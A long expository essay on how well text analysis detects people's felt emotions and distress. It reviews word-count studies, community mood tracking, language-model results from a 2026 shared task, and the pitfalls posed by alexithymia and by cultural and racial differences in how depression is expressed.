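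The same experiments support that conclusion for expressed emotion, but give much weaker support for felt emotion. In the third experiment, 66 people described their feelings after each film. After a comedy, those who used more positive words rated themselves as more amused, but not in a better mood generally. After a film about a funeral, people who used more negative words did not report more sadness or a worse mood.

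These results are compatible because a film can raise a group's average count of negative words through its topic as well as through the feeling it causes. A funeral film makes viewers sadder on average, and it also makes them talk about death and loss. A viewer who felt little still has to describe a funeral, and may use as many sad words as one who cried. To find out whether sadder people get higher scores, a researcher has to compare viewers within the group that watched the funeral, and there the relationship disappears.

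Diaries come closer to ordinary life. For *Detecting Well-Being via Computerized Content Analysis of Brief Diary Entries* (2013), Tov, Ng and colleagues asked 206 students in Singapore to go online every night for three weeks, rate their emotions that day, and describe one good event and one bad one. The descriptions averaged nine words. The researchers pooled each student's descriptions and compared the share of emotion words with the student's average ratings.

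Students who used more negative words reported more sadness and anger (both correlations were 0.32) and more depression (0.28). The correlation between positive words and positive emotion was 0.19. These correlations are clearly above zero but modest, since even 0.32 accounts for only about 10% of the variation between students. The program's separate sadness category had almost no correlation with reported sadness (0.05). Its anger category did somewhat better, and still predicted anger after the researchers controlled for students' other emotions. The word counts could therefore help identify students who felt bad in general, but were poor at identifying those who felt sad in particular.

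In a second study, 139 students described two events twice a week for eight weeks and rated their emotions once a week. Negative words still correlated with negative emotion (0.21 to 0.30), but positive words no longer correlated meaningfully with positive emotion (0.05). Tov and colleagues suggest that the diaries covered too little of the period that students were rating. The first study collected two events a day, while the second collected about one every two days. The researchers recommend at least two samples a day, which few people's public posts would provide.

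The first study also collected less text per person. Each Singapore student wrote about 350 words over three weeks, whereas each American student spoke nearly 2,500 words on the recordings used for the between-person figures. Yet the correlations for negative emotion were about 0.3 for the Singapore students and roughly zero for the American students. The studies differ in other ways, including the country and the version of LIWC, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it makes sense that asking people for the best and worst thing that happened today would get more feeling per word than recording their everyday speech.

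Other between-person studies fit this pattern only partly. *The Language of Well-Being* lists a meta-analysis of laboratory writing and speaking tasks, with over 4,000 people, in which those who used more negative words tended to report more depression. An earlier study that recorded 96 people's everyday speech found no such link. But among 201 Facebook users, those who used more negative words reported more depression, anxiety and stress, although nobody had asked them to write about their feelings. Unprompted text can evidently separate distressed people from others in some settings, even when counts of its emotion words don't track how one person feels from day to day.

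In one analysis, Tov and colleagues followed students over time. They used word lists to sort diary events by whether they were good or bad and by area of life, then compared the results with how satisfied students were with that area. On a day when a student reported a good event involving friends, satisfaction with friends was 0.40 points higher on a seven-point scale. In the second study, which asked about satisfaction over the past week, the difference was only 0.15. One event matters less against a whole week, so a detector that works on the last few hours could look inaccurate when compared with a questionnaire about the last fortnight. The method also missed some bad events, such as "quarreled with a friend", because LIWC counts "friend" as a positive emotion word.

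### Whole communities

Even if word counts can't follow one person's mood, text sentiment may still track the average mood of a large group. Pellert, Metzler and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions*. They ran a large survey on an Austrian newspaper's website, where readers reported their mood each day, and compared the daily averages with the average sentiment of the site's user discussions. The two correlated strongly, both in the level of mood and in changes from one day to the next. They found the same with sentiment from Twitter. They scored sentiment using a combination of trained neural networks and word lists.

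The agreement on day-to-day changes is the more convincing result. Two unrelated series that both drift upwards over several weeks will correlate, but they are unlikely to rise and fall on the same days by chance. The Twitter result shows that the match doesn't depend on the habits of one newspaper's commenters.

Averaging across many people can make a detector track shared mood well even when it measures individual distress poorly. Suppose that distress runs from 0 to 10, and that things everyone shares, such as news and the weather, move people's distress up and down together by about 0.5 points from day to day. Each person's private circumstances add a typical variation of 2 points, and the detector's error on a typical post is 6 points. For one person, the score and distress then correlate at only 0.32. If we average the scores of 2,000 people who post on the same day, the private circumstances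 and the detector's errors mostly cancel, and their combined effect shrinks by a factor of about 45, the square root of 2,000. The shared movement doesn't shrink, because it affects everyone. The average score therefore correlates with the shared mood at 0.96.

With the same numbers, the community's score is a poor guide to any one poster's distress. The shared movement has a variance of 0.25 (0.5 squared), and one person's distress has a total variance of 4.25 (0.25 plus 2 squared). Even a perfect measure of the community's mood would account for only about 6% of the variation in one person's distress. If the student from the first section had come home from her father's funeral on a sunny public holiday, the community's score would have been cheerful while she was grieving.

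A strong community result doesn't show that most people's words reflect how they feel. Suppose that only one poster in ten writes in a way that has any connection to their mood. The community-level correlation would be about 0.35 with 2,000 posters, but 0.97 with 200,000. In the larger community, the detector would track the overall mood closely, even though its scores would be useless for judging the moods of nine posters in ten.

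Pellert and colleagues found that text tracks a community's mood especially well when mood is changing a lot, and the same is true in the example. If the shared movement were 0.1 points a day instead of 0.5, the correlation with 2,000 posters would drop from 0.96 to 0.58, because the errors left after averaging would be larger than the movement.

Averaging removes only errors that differ from person to person. Tov and colleagues describe a study of pager messages sent on 11 September 2001, in which the count of anger words rose sharply through the day. A later check found that many of the messages counted as angry were copies of one automated technical alert, which a machine had sent repeatedly to a single pager. The alert contained the word "critical", which LIWC counts as anger. Collecting more messages wouldn't have fixed the error if the machines had kept sending alerts. Averaging also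 fails when everyone starts discussing a topic on the same day, because the cX term in the equation from the first section then moves together across the whole population.

There is now decent support for claims like Golder and Macy's about mood on Twitter, at least for daily averages and with better detectors than theirs. But their claim was about the time of day, which needs its own test because different people post at 3 a.m. than at noon.

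### Current models and a direct question

Language models process whole sentences, so they should avoid most of the mistakes that word counters make. The best recent evidence comes from SemEval-2026 Task 2, a contest in the same series as the one Muhammad and colleagues ran, but with labels from the writers themselves. American service workers wrote short texts about how they were feeling several times over two weeks or longer, and each time rated their own valence from 0 to 4 and arousal from 0 to 2.

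Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues (2026), in *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, describe the system that came first overall. They gave GPT-5 example texts with the writers' emotions attached and asked it to choose one of 15 labels, such as "Somewhat sad" or "Content, calm", for each new text. They then converted the labels to numbers, which worked better than asking for numbers directly. The examples came from the writer's own earlier entries if the writer appeared in the training data, and from other people if not.

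The system's predictions had a correlation of 0.667 with the writers' ratings for valence and 0.554 for arousal, compared with 0.557 and 0.299 for a simple baseline built on BERT, an older language model. Noor, Latif and colleagues (2026), in *From Affect Prediction to Affect Forecasting*, tested a quite different system of their own on the same 1,737 texts from 91 people, and it reached 0.670 for valence but only 0.449 for arousal. Arousal seems harder to predict than valence, as it was for El-Tawil and colleagues' models.

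These figures are far better than anything word counts have achieved against momentary ratings, but they are composites. The contest combines agreement between writers with agreement within each writer, using Fisher's z, a transformation that makes correlations suitable for averaging. If the composite is a plain average on that scale, 0.667 could mean that both correlations are 0.667, or that the correlation is 0.85 between people and 0.34 within them. For a service that follows users over time, the first result would be very good and the second fairly disappointing. Noor and colleagues warn that a model can score well by learning each person's usual level while missing changes over time.

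An example from Hryhoryeva and colleagues shows how a model's error can fall without the model getting better at detecting changes in a person's feelings. One person wrote "Happy, Excited, Motivation, Energy, Mindful" and rated the entry 2 for valence, the middle of the scale. The same person gave a 2 to three other entries, one of which described a productive Friday that "makes me happy". Without the person's history, the model predicted 4 for the list of happy words, the most pleasant rating. With the history, it correctly predicted 2, because it had learned how this person uses the scale. It could not have become better at detecting changes in feeling, because the person's ratings never changed.

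Knowing someone's earlier ratings seems to help most with predicting arousal. Hryhoryeva and colleagues say their strong arousal result came largely from people the system had already seen. The composite of 0.554 is therefore too optimistic for a new app user, who hasn't rated anything yet.

The larger reservation is that every text was an answer to the question "How are you feeling?", and nearly half of those in the training set were lists of feeling words. Noor and colleagues quote one person who was "content" and "calm" in one entry and rated it at the pleasant end of the scale. About seven hours later the same person wrote "I do not feel well. I keep feeling dizzy" and rated that entry at the unpleasant end. Both ratings are easy to guess from the text. The writers reported their feelings first in words and then in numbers, and the detector had to predict the numbers from the words.

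The word lists don't explain the whole result. On the free-form essays alone, Hryhoryeva and colleagues found a slightly higher correlation for valence (0.685) and a slightly lower one for arousal (0.500). Some of the essays were mostly about errands and meals, so the model was doing more than looking up adjectives. But the essays still answered the same question, for researchers whom the writers had no obvious reason to protect. The bereaved student was also asked directly how she was, but by a friend who would worry, and she wrote "I'm fine, just tired."

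### Forecasting the next rating

An early warning system would have to predict how someone's feelings will change as well as detect how they feel now. One task in the contest was to predict how much a person's valence and arousal would change by the next entry. Text was almost no help in this task. A baseline that used only the person's latest rating reached a correlation of 0.615 for valence and 0.670 for arousal. Adding the BERT representation of the latest text to the organisers' baseline lowered the correlations to 0.430 and 0.405. Hryhoryeva and colleagues won this part of the contest too, with 0.675 and 0.683, using a small network that didn't read the texts at all. Noor and colleagues' forecasting model with text reached only 0.316 and 0.284.

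Noor and colleagues conclude that present feeling depends on the words and future change on the recent history of ratings. That may be right, but the baseline's success is less impressive than it looks, because the latest rating would predict the change even if it were unrelated to the next rating. Someone who has just given the lowest possible rating can only stay there or go up, and someone who has given an unusually high one will probably come down.

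The size of this effect is easy to work out. If people's ratings are equally spread out on both occasions, and the first and second ratings correlate at ρ, then the correlation between the first rating and the change has a size of:

√((1 − ρ) / 2)

If the two ratings are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the formula gives 0.71, which a forecaster could get by always predicting a return to the average. The baseline's scores of 0.615 for valence and 0.670 for arousal correspond to correlations between successive ratings of about 0.24 and 0.10, respectively. So a high score on this task mostly reflects how unstable the ratings are, and 0.670 is not evidence that anyone can predict a crisis from a few earlier ratings.

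BERT turns each text into hundreds of numbers, and a simple model trained on few examples can easily find patterns among them that don't hold up later. Hryhoryeva and colleagues' own network handled this better. On their development data, the best versions with text scored 0.621 for valence and 0.610 for arousal, compared with 0.626 and 0.654 for the best versions without it. This suggests that the text didn't improve the forecast but didn't hurt it much either.

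The final forecasting test had only 46 cases, one per person. A correlation of 0.675 from 46 cases has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.48 to 0.81, so the winning system may be no better than the baseline. Hryhoryeva and colleagues advise caution about small differences in the ranking. They also note that 92% of participants took part for only one two-week period, whereas wellbeing mostly changes over weeks or longer. Text might be quite useful for predicting how someone will feel in two months, and this test would have missed it.

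A developer who claims that a detector predicts deterioration should show that it beats a forecast based on the person's own recent ratings, or at least on their usual level. Users who have never rated their mood have no recent ratings to forecast from, which is one reason companies would like to use text instead.

### Text that nobody asked for

A detector running in the background has to work mostly with text that people produced for reasons other than reporting their feelings. Džubur and Pejović (2025), in *Inferring a Mobile User's Valence and Arousal through On-Screen Text Analysis*, used text far removed from answers to a direct question about feelings. They put an app on the phones of 12 people, mostly university students, for two weeks. After five minutes of continuous phone use, the app asked participants to rate their current valence and arousal, and saved all the text shown on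 the screen during those five minutes. This produced 787 ratings and about 650,000 pieces of text.

Džubur and Pejović then asked a small language model, GPT-5-nano, to predict the ratings. One version got a few examples from the same person, and another got written rules, such as treating urgent text as a sign of high arousal. They compared both with a baseline that ignored the text and always predicted the person's average from earlier ratings. Among the ten people whose results they report, the baseline was as good as or better than both versions of the model for seven on valence and for eight on arousal. They also had the text classified as negative, neutral or positive and compared the result with reported valence. The correlation was 0.143, so the text's sentiment accounted for about 2% of the variation in valence. The correlation between the intensity of the text and reported arousal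 was 0.004.

The contrast with 0.667 is large, but not all of it comes from the missing question. The study had only twelve people, each with a test set of about a dozen ratings, and it used a small model. Most importantly, the users hadn't written most of the text. The app left out messaging and banking apps by default to protect privacy, and much of the remaining text came from Instagram, YouTube and Reddit. A sad Reddit post usually reflects its author's feelings more than the reader's. The study is good evidence against inferring mood from the text on someone's screen, but weaker evidence against inferring it from what they write themselves.

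Džubur and Pejović's baseline, a simple average that ignores the text, is worth copying. A model can appear accurate because most people feel roughly the way they usually do. One participant answered almost every prompt with zeros, and every method, including the baseline, had small errors for that person. An average error of one point on a seven-point scale is unimpressive when ignoring the text does just as well.

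Messages to a chatbot fall between the contest essays and the phone screens. Because the user writes them, they are more likely than a stranger's Reddit post to reflect the user's feelings. But a request to fix a spreadsheet doesn't describe those feelings, even if the user is in tears. The closest evidence is probably the Facebook study, in which people also wrote for their own reasons. Human judges detected some of their feelings, and word counts detected none.

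Counting conversations that contain signs of distress measures only expressed distress. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, for example, may be very useful for deciding how many users need a careful response. But to find out how closely such a detector follows felt distress, someone has to ask the users how they feel.

Testing a detector against users' own reports would not take a huge study. *The Language of Well-Being* reports that 185 people and 1,579 pairs of speech and ratings gave at least an 80% chance of detecting a within-person relationship as small as about 0.12. A chatbot company could recruit a few hundred consenting users and ask each of them for a quick rating several times a week for a month. It should ask outside the conversation, because if the chatbot opens with "How are you feeling?", the user's next messages will be shaped by that question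 and the detector will look better than it is. It should also ask at times when the user hasn't been chatting, to find out whether people write less when they feel worst. The detector should not have access to the ratings, and its predictions should have to be more accurate than simply predicting each user's average rating.

A current model would probably do better than word counts in such a study, since human judges did so on Facebook, and the contest suggests that models can infer a good deal from an essay about someone's day. But it would probably score below 0.667, because much of what people type to a chatbot has little to do with their mood.

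## Testing people who cannot put feelings into words

A detector that agrees fairly well with writers' ratings on average could still work poorly for people with alexithymia, who have difficulty identifying and describing their feelings. They struggle to supply the words a detector relies on, and they may also struggle to give the ratings researchers check it against, so an ordinary validation study could miss the problem.

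### How psychologists measure alexithymia

Lee, Murphy and colleagues (2022), in *Furthering the language hypothesis of alexithymia*, add two parts to that definition: difficulty recognising emotions from bodily signals, and a habit of focusing on outside events more than inner experience.

Most studies measure alexithymia with the 20-item Toronto Alexithymia Scale (TAS-20). People rate statements such as "I often don't know why I am angry" from 1 to 5, so totals range from 20 to 100. By convention, a total of 61 or more counts as alexithymia and 51 to 60 as possible alexithymia. About 10% of the general population has alexithymia, but in one study that Lee and colleagues cite, half of autistic adults reached the cutoff.

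Alexithymia, or difficulty putting feelings into words, often accompanies depression. Lam, Xian and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning for detecting depression in individuals with and without alexithymia*, studied 299 Cantonese-speaking adults, about two thirds of whom had a history of major depression. A psychiatrist's ratings put 70% of those with alexithymia in the depressed range at the time, compared with 16% of those without. The researchers deliberately recruited patients, so neither rate applies to the general population.

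Alexithymia is also associated with bodily complaints. Clinicians first described it in patients with psychosomatic illness. *Alexithymia in Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, a 2018 review, links it to somatization, the tendency to experience distress as physical symptoms.

Psychologists disagree about how well the TAS-20 separates alexithymia from general distress, as *Discriminant Validity of the 20-Item Toronto Alexithymia Scale* (2026) describes. According to *Predictive Discriminant Validity of the 20-Item Toronto Alexithymia Scale* (2026), scores may rise when people are distressed, but people tend to keep their places relative to one another. A "high alexithymia" group used to test a detector may therefore also be a "high distress" group, though the two don't always coincide. In *Using Digital Phenotypes to Identify Individuals With Alexithymia in Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, Meaney,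 Yadav and colleagues (2025) tested 96 Australian veterans with probable post-traumatic stress disorder. The 64 above the TAS-20 cutoff had about the same depression scores as the other 32.

### What they write

As expected, people high in alexithymia tend to use fewer emotion words, but the link is weak. Lee and colleagues pooled 13 studies in which people wrote or spoke freely, usually about an emotional event, and found a correlation of −0.16 between alexithymia and the use of emotional language, or −0.12 without one outlying study. Even the larger correlation accounts for less than 3% of the variation.

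The individual studies conflict. *Eliciting Expressions of Emotion* reports that Roedema and Simons's participants with high alexithymia used fewer emotion words to describe their reactions to pictures, but that Stone and Nielson found no difference. It isn't clear how many of Stone and Nielson's "high alexithymia" students would have reached the usual cutoff of 61. Wotschack and Klann-Delius, in a study that Meaney and colleagues summarise, found that people with high scores used fewer emotion words and a narrower range of them, although their general vocabulary was no worse. So a fluent message doesn't show that the writer can describe her feelings.

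In a follow-up analysis by Lee and colleagues, people higher in alexithymia used fewer positive words (−0.15) but more negative ones (0.21). The researchers suggest that depression may be part of the reason, since depressed people tend to recall bad events when asked for an emotional memory. A detector that counts negative words might therefore give people with alexithymia higher scores than average. Those scores could be right, if the group is more distressed, or they could be a shift error. The correlation can't distinguish the two because it doesn't hold distress constant. It also can't show whether the scores rise by the right amount when someone with alexithymia becomes more distressed.

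There is less evidence about how people with alexithymia describe bodily sensations and facts. The definition of alexithymia suggests that they would report a broken boiler or a headache but not the fear. However, *Only Words Count; the Rest Is Mere Chattering* (2022) notes that most studies have only counted emotion words. Some people who could name the feeling describe distress in bodily terms because their culture favours it, so mentioning a headache isn't good evidence of alexithymia.

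A more direct test is whether readers can tell what the writer felt. In *Language or rating scales based classifications of emotions*, Sikström, Nicolai and colleagues (2024) had 116 Americans write roughly five sentences about a recent period of depression, anxiety, satisfaction or harmony, without using that word. Other people each read one text and summed up the writer's state in five words. From those five words, a program guessed which of the four states the writer had been assigned. It was right 68% of the time for writers who scored below the midpoint on an alexithymia questionnaire and 55% of the time for those above it. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, so the program's advantage over chance was nearly a third smaller for the high scorers.

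The difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04), and each text had about two readers, so the responses weren't fully independent. The program also analyzed only strangers' summaries of the original texts. But the study may understate the difficulty. The "high" group was the upper half of an ordinary sample, so most of its members would not have had marked alexithymia. The researchers also excluded people who didn't follow the instructions, and gave the response "I don't feel anxiety" as an example. Some of those people may have been careless, but a person with severe alexithymia might well answer that way.

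### Vague feelings and missing ones

Low emotional granularity is easy to confuse with alexithymia. Barrett, in *Feelings or Words?* (2004), uses the term low granularity for people who report their feelings mainly as pleasant or unpleasant and make few distinctions within each. Researchers measure granularity by having a person rate several emotions on many occasions. It is low if her sadness, anxiety and anger always rise and fall together, and higher if she is sometimes very sad but not at all anxious.

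Barrett wanted to know whether such people feel emotions less distinctly or just use emotion words more loosely. In one of her studies, 53 students rated their emotions three times a day for 60 days and separately judged how similar emotion words were in meaning. She found some sign that the students' understanding of the words affected their ratings, but the results were also consistent with the ratings reflecting real differences in feeling.

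Lee and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.10 between alexithymia and granularity across 11 studies. Noisy measures probably weaken the correlation, but the two are clearly different and cause different errors. Someone with low granularity may write "I feel awful" whether she is grieving, frightened or furious. A sentiment detector would correctly label that as negative, but a classifier could not reliably choose between sadness and fear. Someone with alexithymia may not write "I feel awful" at all, so both tools could miss her distress.

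Barrett points out that people use the word "tired" for sleepiness, exhaustion, and being miserable or fed up. The bereaved student's "just tired" could mean any of the three.

### What a flatter slope does to an alarm

If people with alexithymia put less of their distress into words, their scores will rise less as their distress rises. This is the slope error from the first section. Its effect on an alarm is easiest to work out if we measure both distress and the score in standard deviations from the average. The slope b is then also the correlation between them, and the noise has a standard deviation of √(1 − b²). If the alarm sounds at one standard deviation above the average score, the chance that it sounds for a person at distress D is

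Φ((bD − 1) / √(1 − b²))

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value.

A person whose distress is two standard deviations above average is more distressed than about 98% of people. With a slope of 0.5, their expected score is 0.5 × 2 = 1, exactly at the threshold, so the alarm sounds 50% of the time. With a slope of 0.2, their expected score is 0.4, so the alarm sounds only when noise adds at least 0.6. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.98, so this happens about 27% of the time.

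| Distress (standard deviations above average) | Chance of an alarm, slope 0.5 | Chance of an alarm, slope 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 15% |
| 1 | 28% | 21% |
| 2 | 50% | 27% |
| 3 | 72% | 34% |

With the flatter slope, an alarm is weak evidence of distress, because someone in severe distress is less than twice as likely to set it off as someone who feels average. A company that only counted alarms wouldn't notice this. If distress is equally common in both groups, the alarm sounds for 16% of people in each. If the group with the flatter slope is more distressed, say by one standard deviation on average, the alarm sounds for 21% of that group. The company might then conclude that its detector was especially sensitive to people with alexithymia, even though it was missing most of those in severe distress.

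Collecting more text can make this worse. Suppose the detector averages four messages written at the same level of distress and keeps the same threshold. If the errors are independent, averaging halves the noise. At a slope of 0.2, the expected score is still 0.4, which is below the threshold, so less noise lowers the chance of an alarm from 27% to 11%.

The slopes of 0.5 and 0.2 are illustrations. Nobody seems to have measured the slope of a text detector's scores against moment-to-moment distress in people high in alexithymia.

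### Tests of language models

Lam and colleagues come closest, though they studied depression rather than momentary distress. The psychiatrist in their study interviewed each person for 15 to 30 minutes using the Hamilton scale, which covers depressive symptoms one by one. The researchers then trained eight language models, BERT and others of its generation, to predict from the transcript whether the psychiatrist's rating was in the depressed range. They compared the models with a seven-item questionnaire that participants filled in themselves.

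They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen depressed person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who isn't depressed. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For people without alexithymia, the questionnaire reached 0.78 and the models 0.77 to 0.88. For the 50 people with alexithymia, the questionnaire fell to 0.35, while the models reached 0.79 to 0.96. None of the models did significantly worse for people with alexithymia, and their scores were related to the psychiatrist's ratings about equally strongly in both groups.

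This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a model could detect distress in an ordinary message from such a person. The psychiatrist asked about each symptom in turn and based the rating on the answers, so the model was largely reconstructing the rating from the same answers in the transcript. People with alexithymia may also find it much easier to say how they have been sleeping than to volunteer that they feel hopeless. The study suggests that direct, concrete questions get useful text from them, but a detector that analyses only what they bring up unprompted would not have those answers.

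The group was also small, with 35 depressed people and 15 who weren't. By a rough calculation, the questionnaire's AUC could be anywhere between 0.18 and 0.52, so it may have been useless rather than misleading. It labelled 39 of the 50 people as depressed, close to the psychiatrist's 35, but it did badly at picking out which people were depressed.

Meaney and colleagues used machine learning to identify alexithymia itself. They recorded the veterans describing a traumatic event for one minute and trained a model on features of their words, voices and faces. Words related to feeling were the most useful single feature. The model's AUC averaged 0.87 but fell to 0.55 in one of the five test rounds. Its average F1 score was 0.78, slightly below the 0.80 that a program would get by calling every veteran alexithymic, since two thirds of them were above the cutoff. The idea is still worth pursuing,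 because a detector that identified writers who tend to leave feelings out could treat their low scores with more caution.

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published test of a current general-purpose language model on ordinary messages from people high in alexithymia, checked against how those people felt. The SemEval-2026 contest doesn't provide one, because the people who wrote its texts had to describe their feelings and then rate them, and people with alexithymia have trouble with both.

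### When the ratings depend on the same ability

Alexithymia can make both a person's self-ratings and their writing reflect distress less strongly, and this shared error can completely hide a slope error. Suppose that each extra unit of distress adds one point to most people's self-rating and five points to their detector score. For people with alexithymia, it adds only 0.4 points to the self-rating and two points to the score. In both groups, the score rises by five points for every point on the self-rating. A developer who compares scores with self-ratings would find no slope error, although the detector responds less than half as strongly to distress in people with alexithymia.

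The TAS-20 has a similar problem. A person has to notice that she is angry before she can agree that she often doesn't know why she is angry. Some people with severe alexithymia therefore probably score in the normal range and end up in the comparison group. This would make a detector's performance look more similar across the two groups than it is.

People with alexithymia do not always understate their distress. Meaney and colleagues cite experiments in which people with the condition reported feeling worse than others in response to unpleasant material, while measures such as heart rate and skin conductance rose less or about the same. Those reports could be exaggerated, perhaps because the TAS-20 partly picks out people who rate everything negatively. They could also be accurate, since people can feel terrible without their heart rate rising much.

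Physiological measures can't show which is right. Barrett notes that decades of research have not found a bodily pattern specific to anger, sadness or fear, and concludes that researchers who want to know whether people feel these emotions have to ask them. Heart rate and skin conductance give some evidence of arousal, so they might reveal a panic that someone describes as feeling "off". They would be much less useful for detecting the student's exhausted grief or for telling distress from excitement.

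Clinical interviews still start from what the patient says, but they help more because an interviewer can follow up on vague answers and ask about sleep, appetite and fatigue, which people can report without naming an emotion. Interviewers can also assess alexithymia with the Toronto Structured Interview for Alexithymia. *Alexithymia in the Narratization of Romantic Relationships* (2024) reports a study in which psychiatric inpatients completed both this interview and the TAS-20, and researchers analysed interview transcripts with LIWC, so it is practical to combine these methods with text analysis.

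People who know someone well, called informants, can report that she has stopped eating or snaps at everyone, even if she doesn't recognize her own distress. They can also help identify alexithymia. *Alexithymia and Impaired Mentalization* (2025) uses both self-ratings and informants' ratings on the TAS-20. However, informants see only what a person shows, so their ratings of her distress are closer to perceived distress than to felt distress.

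Momentary self-reports are still worth collecting. *Individual differences in alexithymia modulate cognition-emotion interactions in daily life ongoing experiences* (2026), an experience-sampling study, found that signs of careless or restricted answering were about as common at high levels of alexithymia as at low ones. This shows the participants took the task seriously, but their answers may still have been inaccurate. It probably helps to ask people to interpret their feelings as little as possible, with one rating from unpleasant to pleasant and a few questions about sleep, tension and what they have been doing.

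A study that compared a detector with these ratings, interviews and informant reports would be much stronger than one that used self-report alone, particularly if the slope were lower for people with alexithymia on all three measures. Researchers would need about 134 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between correlations of 0.5 and 0.2. If 10% of the population has alexithymia, they would have to screen around 1,340 people to find 134 who have it.

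## Testing across cultures, languages and social groups

People with alexithymia may leave a feeling out of their writing because they can't describe it. Others can describe their feelings easily but have learned different habits about which ones to mention, to whom, and in what words. A detector that fits one group's habits can be wrong about another group, even if every writer is articulate and honest.

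### How display norms affect text

Display norms influence which feelings people voice. *Measurement invariance of the center for epidemiological studies depression scale* cites earlier studies in which Chinese participants valued calm more than Western participants did, and Western participants valued excitement more. Showing depressed feelings also tends to be less acceptable in East Asian cultures, because it can threaten close relationships and mental illness carries a stigma. If a detector learned from enthusiastic writers that a flat message means low mood, it would score many contented people as slightly distressed, a shift error. A norm of moderating every feeling could also cause a slope error.

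How people describe distress can also depend on whom they are talking to. Dere, Sun and colleagues (2013), in *Beyond “somatization” and “psychologization”*, describe a study of 1,146 patients in 14 countries that found a similar balance of physical and psychological symptoms in every country. But patients at walk-in centres, who had no regular doctor, were more likely to bring up physical symptoms than patients seeing their family doctor.

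A phrase can mean different things in different communities. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, give the example of "You're a fool", which may sound insulting to White Americans but is often banter among African Americans. Translation raises the same problem. Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, note that "I feel frustrated" has a direct Chinese translation, but a Chinese speaker in the same situation may well say something else.

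### Bodily and psychological accounts of depression

The best-studied difference is how often people with depression report mainly physical symptoms. In 1980 the psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman interviewed 100 patients diagnosed with neurasthenia, or "weakness of nerves", at a hospital in China's Hunan province. The diagnosis covers symptoms such as fatigue and poor sleep. He concluded that 87 of them had some form of depression by American criteria, yet 90% had complained of headaches and only 9% of depressed mood. A detector that searched those complaints for sadness would have missed almost all of these patients.

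Ryder, Yang and Heine, in *Somatization vs. Psychologization of Emotional Distress*, distinguish three possible explanations for why patients with depression report mainly physical symptoms. Patients may experience depression mainly in the body, they may have both physical and psychological symptoms but pay more attention to the physical ones, or they may feel both equally and choose to mention only the physical ones. Careful questioning should bring out the psychological symptoms in the second and third cases, but not in the first.

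A 2008 study led by Ryder directly compared 175 psychiatric outpatients in the Chinese city of Changsha with 107 Euro-Canadian outpatients in Toronto. The Chinese patients reported more physical symptoms when they described their problems freely and when an interviewer went through a list, but not on a written questionnaire. The gap in the free descriptions shrank considerably once the researchers controlled for demographics. The Chinese patients also reported fewer psychological symptoms, and this difference was stronger and more consistent, so it may be just as accurate to say that the Canadians emphasised their psychological symptoms. These results fit the second and third explanations better than the first.

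Part of the difference came from a tendency to focus outward, which counts towards the alexithymia score, but the two groups did not differ significantly in difficulty identifying or describing feelings. A high score could therefore partly reflect a cultural habit.

Dere and colleagues later compared the same patients symptom by symptom using differential item functioning, which checks whether people from different groups with the same total score tend to answer a particular question differently. Relative to their other psychological symptoms, the Chinese patients reported more depressed mood and the Canadians more hopelessness. In the free descriptions, 56% of the Chinese patients and 48.6% of the Canadians mentioned depressed mood, a difference that chance could easily explain. Hopelessness came up among 8.4% of the Canadians and 1.1% of the Chinese, or about nine people against two, so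 the exact ratio is unreliable. Still, a detector that relied on expressions of hopelessness would probably underestimate distress in the Changsha patients, while one that looked for sadness might not.

Dere and colleagues worked at the same facility as Kleinman, about 25 years later. Their 56% is not directly comparable with Kleinman's 9%, because his patients all had a neurasthenia diagnosis, which doctors there now rarely use. Still, how patients presented their distress seems to have changed a great deal within a generation, so a detector validated on one generation may not work for the next. The newer patients had also come to an urban psychiatric clinic. People who live in rural areas, or who see a general practitioner about insomnia, may still say much less about mood.

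### Markers of depression that don't carry over

Depressed people tend to use "I", "me" and "my" more often, and researchers long thought this marker held almost everywhere. The review *Language, Speech, and Facial Expression Features for Artificial Intelligence–Based Detection* cites a meta-analysis by Edwards and Holtzman suggesting that the link was weak but equally present across ages, genders and kinds of text.

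Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, tested whether the link between depression and "I" words held for both Black and White Americans. They recruited 868 Facebook users, half of them Black and half White, with similar ages and genders in each group. Participants shared their status updates and completed the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire. White participants with more severe depression used "I" words more. Black participants used these words more than White participants overall, but no more often when they were more depressed.

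The researchers also looked at 23 groups of negative words associated with depression in the sample as a whole. Five of them, including words about worthlessness, self-criticism and not belonging, were associated with depression only among White participants. The other 18 showed no significant difference by race, so the study doesn't rule out signs of depression in Black Americans' posts.

Rai and colleagues then trained models on one group's posts to predict PHQ-9 scores and tested them on both groups. The table gives the correlations between predicted and reported scores.

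| Posts used for training | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants' | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black participants' | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The first model accounted for about 15% of the variation in depression among White participants and under 2% among Black participants. With 434 people in each group, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Training on Black participants' posts didn't help, so a mismatch between training and test data can't be the only cause of the poor result. A second set of models, built on BERT, showed the same pattern.

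The reason for this is less clear. Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in features they didn't examine, such as tone of voice. In Penn Medicine's *Depression in Black people unnoticed by AI analyzing social media*, Rai adds that models may need more data, or that stigma may keep people from posting about depression. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, argues that the setting is a more likely cause, because Facebook posts are public and people who face racism have extra reason to keep mental illness out of them. He expects more signs of depression in text messages, therapy or conversations with a chatbot, which people may see as less judgmental. He also thinks newer models might interpret the posts better, since BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia.

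Both suggestions are plausible, but De Freitas offers no new data from private text or newer models. Rai's study also matched people only on age and gender, so differences in income or in who reads the posts could play a part. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features*, a 2026 paper, still describes the racial difference as emerging evidence. The finding gives developers a strong reason to test, but it is not an established fact about how Black Americans write.

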